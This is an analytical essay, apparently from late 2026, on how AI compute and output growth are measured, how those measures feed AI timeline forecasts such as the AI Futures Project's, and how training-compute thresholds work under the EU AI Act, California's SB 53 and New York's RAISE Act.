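Growth from 2023 to 2024 was almost the same. Spending grew by about 144% a year, physical compute by 213% and quality-adjusted output by more than 2,000%.

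Korinek and McKelvey hold the rent of each type of chip constant, so their spending figures change only with the number and mix of chips. They set each rent at the lowest contract price, since most large customers sign long private contracts. As a check, they repeated the estimate using worldwide chip sales, and found that spending grew by 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025, compared with 145% and 142% for the United States. They attribute the difference to geography, but the 2024 figures are too far apart for the check to be much reassurance.

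The factor of 16 for inference matters most. It comes from weekly prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many models. Demirer and colleagues (2025) had sorted these models into tiers by ability, and Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model in each tier and link its monthly price changes into an index. A new tier enters the index only in its second month, so the high price of a new frontier model doesn't count as inflation. The index falls by 97% a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens as it did a year earlier. But models' answers to benchmark questions have also been getting 2.2 times as long each year, so a dollar buys only about 16 times as many answers (35 divided by 2.2), and the price per answer falls by 94% a year.

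That number depends on several assumptions. The data cover the price of reading a prompt, but the correction is for longer answers, which customers pay for at the price of written tokens. The calculation also applies the savings on the cheapest model in each tier to all spending on inference, including spending by customers who stay with a more expensive model. And it assumes constant profit margins, because it combines the cost of computing with the price of tokens. If sellers cut prices by 10% only by accepting less profit, the same chips would produce the same number of tokens, but the calculation would show 11% more output.

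For training, Korinek and McKelvey multiply physical compute by 2.8, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress. For inference, they start from spending. They rightly chose different starting points because token prices already reflect faster chips, while estimates of algorithmic progress don't.

The last step, taking the simple average of 39 and 8.9 to get 24-fold growth, also raises the total. When prices change this quickly, statisticians usually prefer a Fisher index, which uses weights from both the earlier and the later year. With half of spending in each category in both years, the Fisher index gives about 18.5-fold growth, or 1,750% instead of more than 2,000%. Korinek and McKelvey do use a Fisher index for a broader measure they call AI GDP, which adds the AI companies' margins and subtracts inputs such as electricity and human labour.

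That measure shows that a quality-adjusted quantity is a poor guide to economic value. Nominal AI GDP in 2025 was $250 billion. At 2023 prices it was $31 trillion, more than the US economy produced in 2023. Nobody would have paid $31 trillion for the AI output of 2025. The economics blog Conversable Economist notes that users may value extra speed and power less as they get more of it. Korinek and McKelvey warn that the link between benchmark results and economic value is uncertain. They calculate that if all the measured improvement had reached final output, it would have added two percentage points to US growth in 2024 and four in 2025, which they treat as an upper bound.

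### Why the published rates disagree

Other researchers have estimated how fast AI services get cheaper. An OECD index by André and colleagues (2025), which covers several kinds of model, fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find that the price of a given benchmark result falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the yearly fall at 13-fold, the rate that Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimate for the lowest price of reaching a given level of performance. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* implies a 64-fold yearly fall on two coding benchmarks.

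The last column of this table shows how much US inference output would have grown in 2025 if each rate had applied to the 2.4-fold growth in spending that Korinek and McKelvey estimate:

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall in price per year | Implied growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Each listing's own price | 1.07-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Bontadini and colleagues, token price | Launch prices of leading models | 1.3-fold | 3.2-fold |
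| Zhu, hedonic | All models with ability scores | 1.4- to 2.4-fold | 3.4- to 5.9-fold |
| OECD | Several kinds of model, weighted by demand | 2.4-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given benchmark result | 5- to 10-fold | 12- to 24-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest route to a given performance | 13-fold | 31-fold |
| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model in each ability tier | 16-fold | 39-fold |
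| Hard coding tasks | Lowest cost of a given score | 64-fold | 155-fold |

The slow rates describe the whole market or its leading products, and the fast ones describe the price of a fixed level of performance, usually from the cheapest supplier. Demirer and colleagues found that models of similar ability sell at widely different prices, so a cheap new model can lower the minimum price while most listings stay the same. The rate also depends on the starting price. The first model to reach a score is usually expensive and cheaper ones soon follow, so studies that track recently reached scores tend to find faster falls than studies that track easy tasks, whose price is already low. Cottier and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

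But tracking the cheapest model does not by itself produce a tenfold fall. Zhu found that the lowest price among models above the January 2025 median of ability fell by 37% a year, and the lowest price among those above the 75th percentile fell by 57%. Both figures are within the range of the hedonic estimates, so other differences between the studies must explain much of the gap.

Weighting is one likely explanation. Zhu's main index counts every listing equally, regardless of how many customers it has. Zhu also calculated a hedonic index for 56 models with data on their use in 2025. It fell sevenfold in a year with equal weights and 22-fold with models weighted by tokens. Customers had evidently moved to the models that offered more for the money. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that an index of what customers bought would fall much faster than 40% a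 year. These indexes also use posted prices, so if discounts for large customers grew, actual prices fell even faster.

The results also depend on the period covered. The OECD figures end in January 2025, when Zhu's begin, and Zhu's index stopped falling in 2026. Emberson and Roodman's average goes back to 2023. Zhu's data show no decline in price per task, but they include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of the cheapest options, so the two results don't contradict each other.

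Finally, the price of a token and the price of a task can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that the number of tokens needed for the same score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, fell from 43 million in April 2025 to 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. A token index would show a steep price rise, although the customer paid about a third as much for the same result. The correction for longer answers in Korinek and McKelvey's index would also go the wrong way, because it assumes that the number of tokens keeps growing.

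The relevant price for a customer who can switch models freely is the cost of a task on the cheapest adequate model. A statistical office that wants to deflate total spending on AI needs an index of everything customers buy, weighted by how much of each product they buy. No published index yet covers the whole market this way with monthly data on tokens per task.

### Benchmark-adjusted inputs in forecasts

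A forecaster might want to use quality-adjusted output as an input, on the theory that a rapidly growing supply of AI work will produce more capable models. Dividing spending by a hedonic price index gives such a quantity. With Zhu's regression, its logarithm is:

> ln(adjusted input) = ln(spending) − ln(posted price) + βθ

The adjusted input includes θ, the benchmark ability that the forecaster wants to predict. If spending and posted prices stay constant for five years while ability rises by one unit a year for an unrelated reason, the adjusted input still grows by β each year. A regression of ability on this input would then fit perfectly, even though spending had not changed. To extend the input another year, the forecaster would first have to know that year's ability.

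Effective compute has a similar weakness, but it starts from a measured number of operations. In Zhu's index, the entire decline comes from the ability term. In Korinek and McKelvey's estimate for inference, spending accounts for about a quarter of the growth, measured in logarithms, and the price index for the rest.

Benchmark errors make the problem worse because they affect both sides of the forecast in the same direction. If a small model has seen the test questions, it may enter a higher ability tier than it deserves. The price of that tier then falls, and the estimated output of AI rises. The contamination also raises the benchmark score that this output is supposed to explain, so the forecast looks more accurate. Revisions can have the same effect. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that the ECI moved to a new statistical model on 4 November 2026, and any input that uses the index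 changes with it, including its past values.

Using only last year's adjusted input does not remove the circularity. Past scores often predict future scores, but a forecaster can extrapolate them directly without presenting the trend as the effect of an input. A forecaster could also try to avoid the circularity by adjusting the input with one set of benchmarks and predicting results on another. That test would be fairer but not independent, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest. The typical rank correlation between Zhu's anchors is 0.81, and the same training data can contaminate several of them.

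A forecaster testing whether more resources lead to more capable models should therefore use spending and physical compute, the first two rows of Korinek and McKelvey's calculation. Estimates of both can be wrong, but neither rises automatically when benchmark scores rise.

Price indexes for AI output are more useful for predicting how soon an existing ability will become affordable. A task that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 in a year at the rates in Gundlach and colleagues' price study, about $60 at Zhu's main estimate and $93 at the matched-model rate. The $10 to $20 range suits a customer willing to switch to the cheapest model that can do the task, and the $93 figure suits one who stays with the same model. The level of ability is fixed in advance and only its price has to be predicted, so the forecast is not circular.

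## What forecasts do with each measure

If every measure keeps growing at its recent rate, the wait for a thousandfold increase ranges from 3 years to 23:

| Quantity | Recent growth | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one chip, same number format | Doubles every 2.3 years | 23 years |
| Price-performance | 1.49-fold a year | 17 years |
| Installed compute | 3.3-fold a year | 6 years |
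| Installed compute with threefold yearly algorithmic progress | 9.9-fold a year | 3 years |

The date by which computing power grows a thousandfold from its December 2026 level depends on the measure. A laboratory that owns a fixed number of chips and keeps replacing them with the newest model would wait 23 years, until 2049. With a fixed budget, it would wait 17 years, until 2044. The industry as a whole would need only 6 years, until 2032, because it buys more chips every year. Also counting each operation as worth three times as much every year shortens the industry's wait to 3 years, until 2029.

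A forecaster can substitute one measure for another only if everything the narrower one leaves out stays constant. Chip speed can't substitute for training compute, because developers are also using more chips and training for longer. Epoch AI splits the growth in training runs, about 4.2-fold a year, into faster chips (1.41-fold), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer runs (1.53-fold). Chip speed accounts for only about a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Training compute would grow a thousandfold in about 5 years at the full rate, or 7 if runs stopped getting longer.

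The 3-year figure is the easiest to misuse. The algorithmic multiplier applies to the compute needed to train a model to a given level, but much of the installed stock is used to serve customers, and no developer has more than a small part of it. So 3 years is a poor estimate of the time until a model has a thousand times today's effective training compute. The 17-year figure is too long for a laboratory with a fixed budget that can adopt better algorithms as they appear. Including threefold annual algorithmic progress, its effective compute would grow a thousandfold in under 5 years.

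### From the speed of a brain to effective compute

The earliest compute-based forecasts measured computing power as a speed. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and asked when computers would match it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 revised the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg both predicted the late 2020s in about 2000. Their dates have held up well, but a machine as fast as a brain still has to be trained, and speed doesn't measure how much computation training takes.

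Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used an amount instead. Cotra estimated the compute it would take to train something like a human brain, converted expected algorithmic progress into extra training compute, and asked when developers would have enough. The median was 2050, for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasts of this kind come down to one division:

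> years to milestone = ln(required ÷ current effective compute) ÷ (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Both growth rates are in natural logarithms. Suppose the milestone needs a million times today's effective compute, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold:

| Assumption | Years to milestone |
|---|---|
| As stated | 5.3 |
| Requirement ten times higher | 6.2 |
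| Compute growth halves in logarithms, to 2.1-fold a year | 7.5 |
| Compute growth and algorithmic progress both halve | 10.6 |

A tenfold error in the requirement, which critics of the brain comparison usually dispute, shifts this forecast by less than a year. An error in the growth rates shifts it far more, especially if slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept the brain-based requirement and added a feedback loop in which software and hardware improve faster as AI takes over more research tasks. It divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute it takes to get from AI that can do 20% of them to AI that can do them all. With Davidson's own settings, the model gave a median date of 2040 for human-level AI. Compute and algorithms then both advanced faster than he had assumed. Correcting those settings,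 without changing the model's structure, moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

In *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, investors decide how much to spend on compute based on what AI can earn, and they pay extra if they expand quickly. With its median settings, the model gives 2034. Compute growth is an output of the model as well as an input to AI progress, so someone who doubts the result has to dispute the economic assumptions behind the investment.

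### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, also measures progress in effective compute, but uses test results to set the requirement. It originally used the *time horizon*, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The project extrapolates the horizon to the level it thinks an *Automated Coder* would need. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers.

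*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) shows how much a forecast depends on the doubling time. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month. At the historical doubling time of 218 days, a model would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1. A twofold error in o1's horizon would move that date by seven months. But *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at 3.5 months, which would shorten the wait to 2.3 years.

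In December 2025, the project's new model put full automation of coding five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, in December 2031 instead of January 2027. The project attributes the delay to four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for the time-horizon trend and other parameters | 1 year |
| Less help from AI in research before full automation | 2 years |
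| Slower growth in compute and human labour | 1 year |
| Experiment compute counted as an input to software progress | 1 year |

Compute accounts for at most two of the five years, since one of the changes also covers labour. The assumed link between effective compute and the horizon has a larger effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, preferred a trend in which each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last. The model gave 2029 with that trend and 2034 with ordinary exponential growth and everything else the same.

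By August 2026 the project had two other ways to set the requirement, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and a simple version of this method needs no compute figure. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, expected uplift minus 1 to double every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On those assumptions, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

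Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods and took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. I would give the agreement little weight if one person picked the parameters for all three, and the project acknowledges that it may have been biased towards its existing views.

 The three authors' own medians for an Automated Coder still ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

The compute inputs got little attention. Halstead notes that they had not changed since December 2025, although he had since come to expect more spending on data centres. In the same update, the AI Futures Project switched its main display from effective compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), partly because treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The two measures are interchangeable inside the model, because each tenfold rise in effective compute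 adds the same number of ECI points.

The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR studied Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. METR guessed that AI now causes about 80% of the extra pace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

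They kept the model and discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate. In the rest, the median date for a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which would make human AI researchers unnecessary, was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 made the date later, because it implies slower growth in AI's contribution. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They base the change on evidence about research speed, and none of the methods they list starts from a new compute forecast.

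### What a compute slowdown would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, asks how much later AI would reach a given time horizon if compute grew more slowly. The model has two equations:

> horizon = F(A × C)
>
> dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. F can be any smooth function. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If experiment compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing λ/β times as fast. When training and experiments also keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, the equations combine into one:

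> growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. Both the horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. A 1% rise in research compute therefore lengthens the horizon by about 0.9%, half of it through better algorithms. They also infer that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year (95% interval about 2 to 37), which is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate from text-prediction error. Because the interval is so wide, the agreement is not strong evidence for either figure.

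For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projection to 2030, as the press reported it in September 2025, and extended the growth rate of its final year. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. On this path compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then slows:

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
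| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14 in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives one year late, and one due in 2032 arrives four years late. This is why some forecasters think human-level AI will come either soon or much later. *METR Time Horizons* describes the reasoning, which is that continuing to expand at the present pace after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

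Because these equations treat compute as the only limit on research, Whitfill and colleagues also test a version in which human labour matters. In that version, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If compute growth fell from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year, research labour would have to grow about 7.5-fold a year to avoid any slowdown.

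No company could hire at that rate, but AI might supply the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding. Because training compute supplies part of the growth in effective compute, doubling that growth through algorithms alone would require them to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers' progress also depends on experiments, so their labour would have to speed up by 4 to 9 times. Cotra arrives at roughly 10 after allowing for ideas that have become harder to find. If most of that tenfold gain came within a year, it would have offset the slowdown in the example, but only while the gains continued.

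Recent data also fit the proportional rule poorly. OpenAI's compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate up to 2025. A doubling time of 3.5 months means that the horizon grows about elevenfold a year, so under the rule research compute should have been growing at about that rate. Epoch AI estimates that compute, including compute that serves customers, grew 4.5-fold at OpenAI and 5.7-fold at Anthropic in 2025. Something other than the quantity of compute has sped up progress, and if that continues, the delays in the table are probably too long.

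### How well compute predicts tested ability

Compute predicts ability best among models that differ in little else. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured ability by time horizon and estimated most of the horizons from benchmark results. After allowing for differences in level between families and between benchmarks, a single common slope for compute explained 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

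The line flattened for the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the big models had too little data for their size. Replacing actual compute with the smallest amount that would have given the same prediction error raised the figure to 95%. Some flattening remained, and a curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, at 97%. Thirty data points from two families are too few to show whether the line or the curve is right, but the choice changes the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

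Ranking models from different generations by training compute can put the less capable one first. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 came out later and was more capable. Kokotajlo attributes the faster progress since 2024 to developers beginning to expand reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and this plausibly explains the GPT-5 result too. Extra compute for reinforcement learning brought large gains while it was still a small part of the total, but Kokotajlo expected those gains to slow once it became the larger part.

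A developer's total research compute might predict better, since it includes the experiments that produce better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their checks that training takes only a tenth of this total. In 2025, OpenAI's total grew and its models improved, even though the training run for its main model shrank. The total is also harder to distort by moving work between stages of training.

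Comparisons between companies are less encouraging. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had about a third more compute than Anthropic by Epoch AI's estimates, yet *My picture of the present in AI* judges Google DeepMind's models to be substantially worse at programming, AI research and working as agents. Epoch's totals include compute for customers, however, and five companies are too few for a regression. Within a single company, OpenAI, research compute and time horizon both form nearly straight lines over time on a logarithmic scale, but so would anything else that grew steadily over those years, including its staff.

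Anthropic's acceleration offers a better test because the growth of capability changed abruptly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) considers training compute, hiring, data and algorithms, and concludes that a change in the growth of training compute does not explain the faster pace. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because, as the report discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

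A rough calculation still supports METR. The score of Anthropic's models on an internal version of the ECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. If the first rate corresponds to 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute and threefold annual algorithmic progress, and each tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same number of points, then the second rate requires effective compute to grow about 150-fold a year. With algorithms still improving threefold a year, training compute would have had to grow about 50-fold, but Anthropic's entire stock of computing power grew 5.7-fold in 2025.

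The size of the acceleration is less certain than its interval suggests, since other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Its cause is also disputed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have expanded reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. METR acknowledges that other factors probably contributed at first, and its figure of 80% applies only to October 2026, but the evidence that would settle the question is redacted. Under either explanation, a forecast based on the amount of training compute would have missed the change.

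### Where past forecasts went wrong

In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened:

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
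| Time horizon at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd attributes the missed forecasts to the capability trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread percentages. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

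Todd's FrontierMath forecast underestimated the pace of progress by about a factor of four. Todd expected scores of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which implies about one unit of progress a year on an S-shaped curve of the kind used for the ECI. Actual scores rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% nine months later, or about four units a year. The mistake was almost certainly in the step from compute to capability, because only an enormous underestimate of compute growth could otherwise explain it, and training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year for a long time.

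Todd also cites a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. In December 2024, their median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but according to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI scored a survey of forecasts for 2025, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and models reached 72.6%. The largest error was 20 percentage points, on the cybersecurity test Cybench. A wrong growth rate has less time to compound over one year, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2030 will be.

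Davidson's model is the clearest case of a wrong compute input, but its input for algorithmic progress was wrong too. *AI 2027* had trouble mainly with deriving research speed from its inputs. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts objected that this average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of the prediction. Nine months later, METR estimated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. The two assessments measure slightly different things, but data centres take longer than nine months to plan and build, so they can't explain a swing of that size.

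## Training-compute thresholds in law

A forecaster can stop using training compute as soon as it no longer predicts capability. Legislators can't change course as quickly, because companies need to know before they train a model what duties will follow. Four limits on training compute apply now or will soon, and a US executive order set others until January 2025:

| Rule | Limit | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
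|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | In use, not binding | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force | Reports on models and incidents, plus a risk framework for large companies |
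| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | In force from 1 January 2027 | Published safety protocols for large companies |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations per model, 10²⁰ per second per cluster | Revoked | Reports to the federal government |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, but has no simple test for recognising one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because the Act mentions a billion parameters as a typical minimum size, and eight models of roughly that size took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

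A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it was trained only to play chess or transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if its training used less than 10²³ FLOP. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models don't have to meet the first two requirements unless the model poses systemic risk.

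The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has *high-impact capabilities*, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins.

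A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The European Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for rebuttal, and the extra duties apply while it decides. It treats "most advanced" as a standard that changes over time, and it will consider how far a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer whose model is just above the threshold should therefore find the presumption easier to rebut as the most advanced models improve. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

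A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the limit for modifying it would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company cannot find or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The Commission tied the limit to the original compute because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. Few companies come close to the limit. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's own supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model learned from example answers, took 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1% of the total.

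According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

### California, New York and the revoked US order

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Including integers matters because some designs replace floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic, which takes fewer computing resources. The law applies to a developer as soon as it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute.

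Every such developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight. A start-up that crosses 10²⁶ operations with investors' money but has little revenue only has to publish the release reports and report safety incidents.

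New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of the models it covers. The original version also required compute costs above $100 million. At the October 2026 H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour and 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $190 million. At $1.40 an hour, the cost would be slightly less than $100 million, so coverage under the original version could have depended on rental prices.

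The revoked federal order had the same limit of 10²⁶ operations for models, and a separate limit of 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters. About 101,000 H100s reach that speed with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster could train a model at the 10²⁶ limit in 29 days. But the order did not specify a number format for measuring a cluster's speed. The first cluster of 100,000 H100s, which xAI opened in Memphis in July 2024, had a peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, just below the limit, and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, well above it.

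### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers estimate the total number of operations rather than counting each one. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to do this, and the EU guidelines accept both. One is to multiply the chips' total running time by their peak speed and by utilisation.

One of the Commission's eight reference models took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s. If the chips ran at 50% of their 16-bit peak, each performed about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The total would be 370,000 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

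The other method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. A reference model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Only the smaller model exceeds the 10²³ indicator, because it was trained on about eleven times as much data.

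For 23 models with enough published information to apply both methods, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Hardware records cover everything the chips did, so a developer can't easily separate out the work that counts toward a legal threshold. They also miss computation on other companies' machines. The size-and-data method can assign each operation to a stage of training, but the developer has to disclose the model's design and the amount of data, which many companies keep secret.

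Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and use their geometric mean, which is within about 18% of each when the two differ by a factor of 1.4. The European Commission instead lets developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. With an error of that size, the true total could be on either side of the limit if the estimate is between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers must document their assumptions, so the Commission can examine them in such cases.

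### What counts as training

The estimate also depends on which computation it includes:

| Activity | EU guidelines (10²⁵ limit) | Erben and colleagues | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Yes, unless the data are public | No | Not specified |
| Training a separate teacher or reward model | No | Usually not | Not specified |
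| Failed experiments | No | No | Not specified |
| Answering users after release | No | No | No |

For the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the EU guidelines generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For models without systemic risk, they count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. All operations count equally, whatever the number format. Later versions that a company builds from the same pre-training run count as the same model, so the compute it uses for fine-tuning is added to the original total.

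Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count because the model produces its practice attempts through inference, which can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while learning from it took about 10¹¹. Counting only the learning step would miss 99.8% of the total. Erben and colleagues would count both steps, because the games had little value for training any other system.

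One proposal would leave out synthetic data that other developers could reuse, comparing it to an ordinary dataset. An auditor would also struggle to tell which text a model had generated, or how much compute was used to generate it. But the preamble to the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in training compute, and the Commission follows it. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the developer must count the compute used for all 100. The Commission does leave out public synthetic data, because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text.

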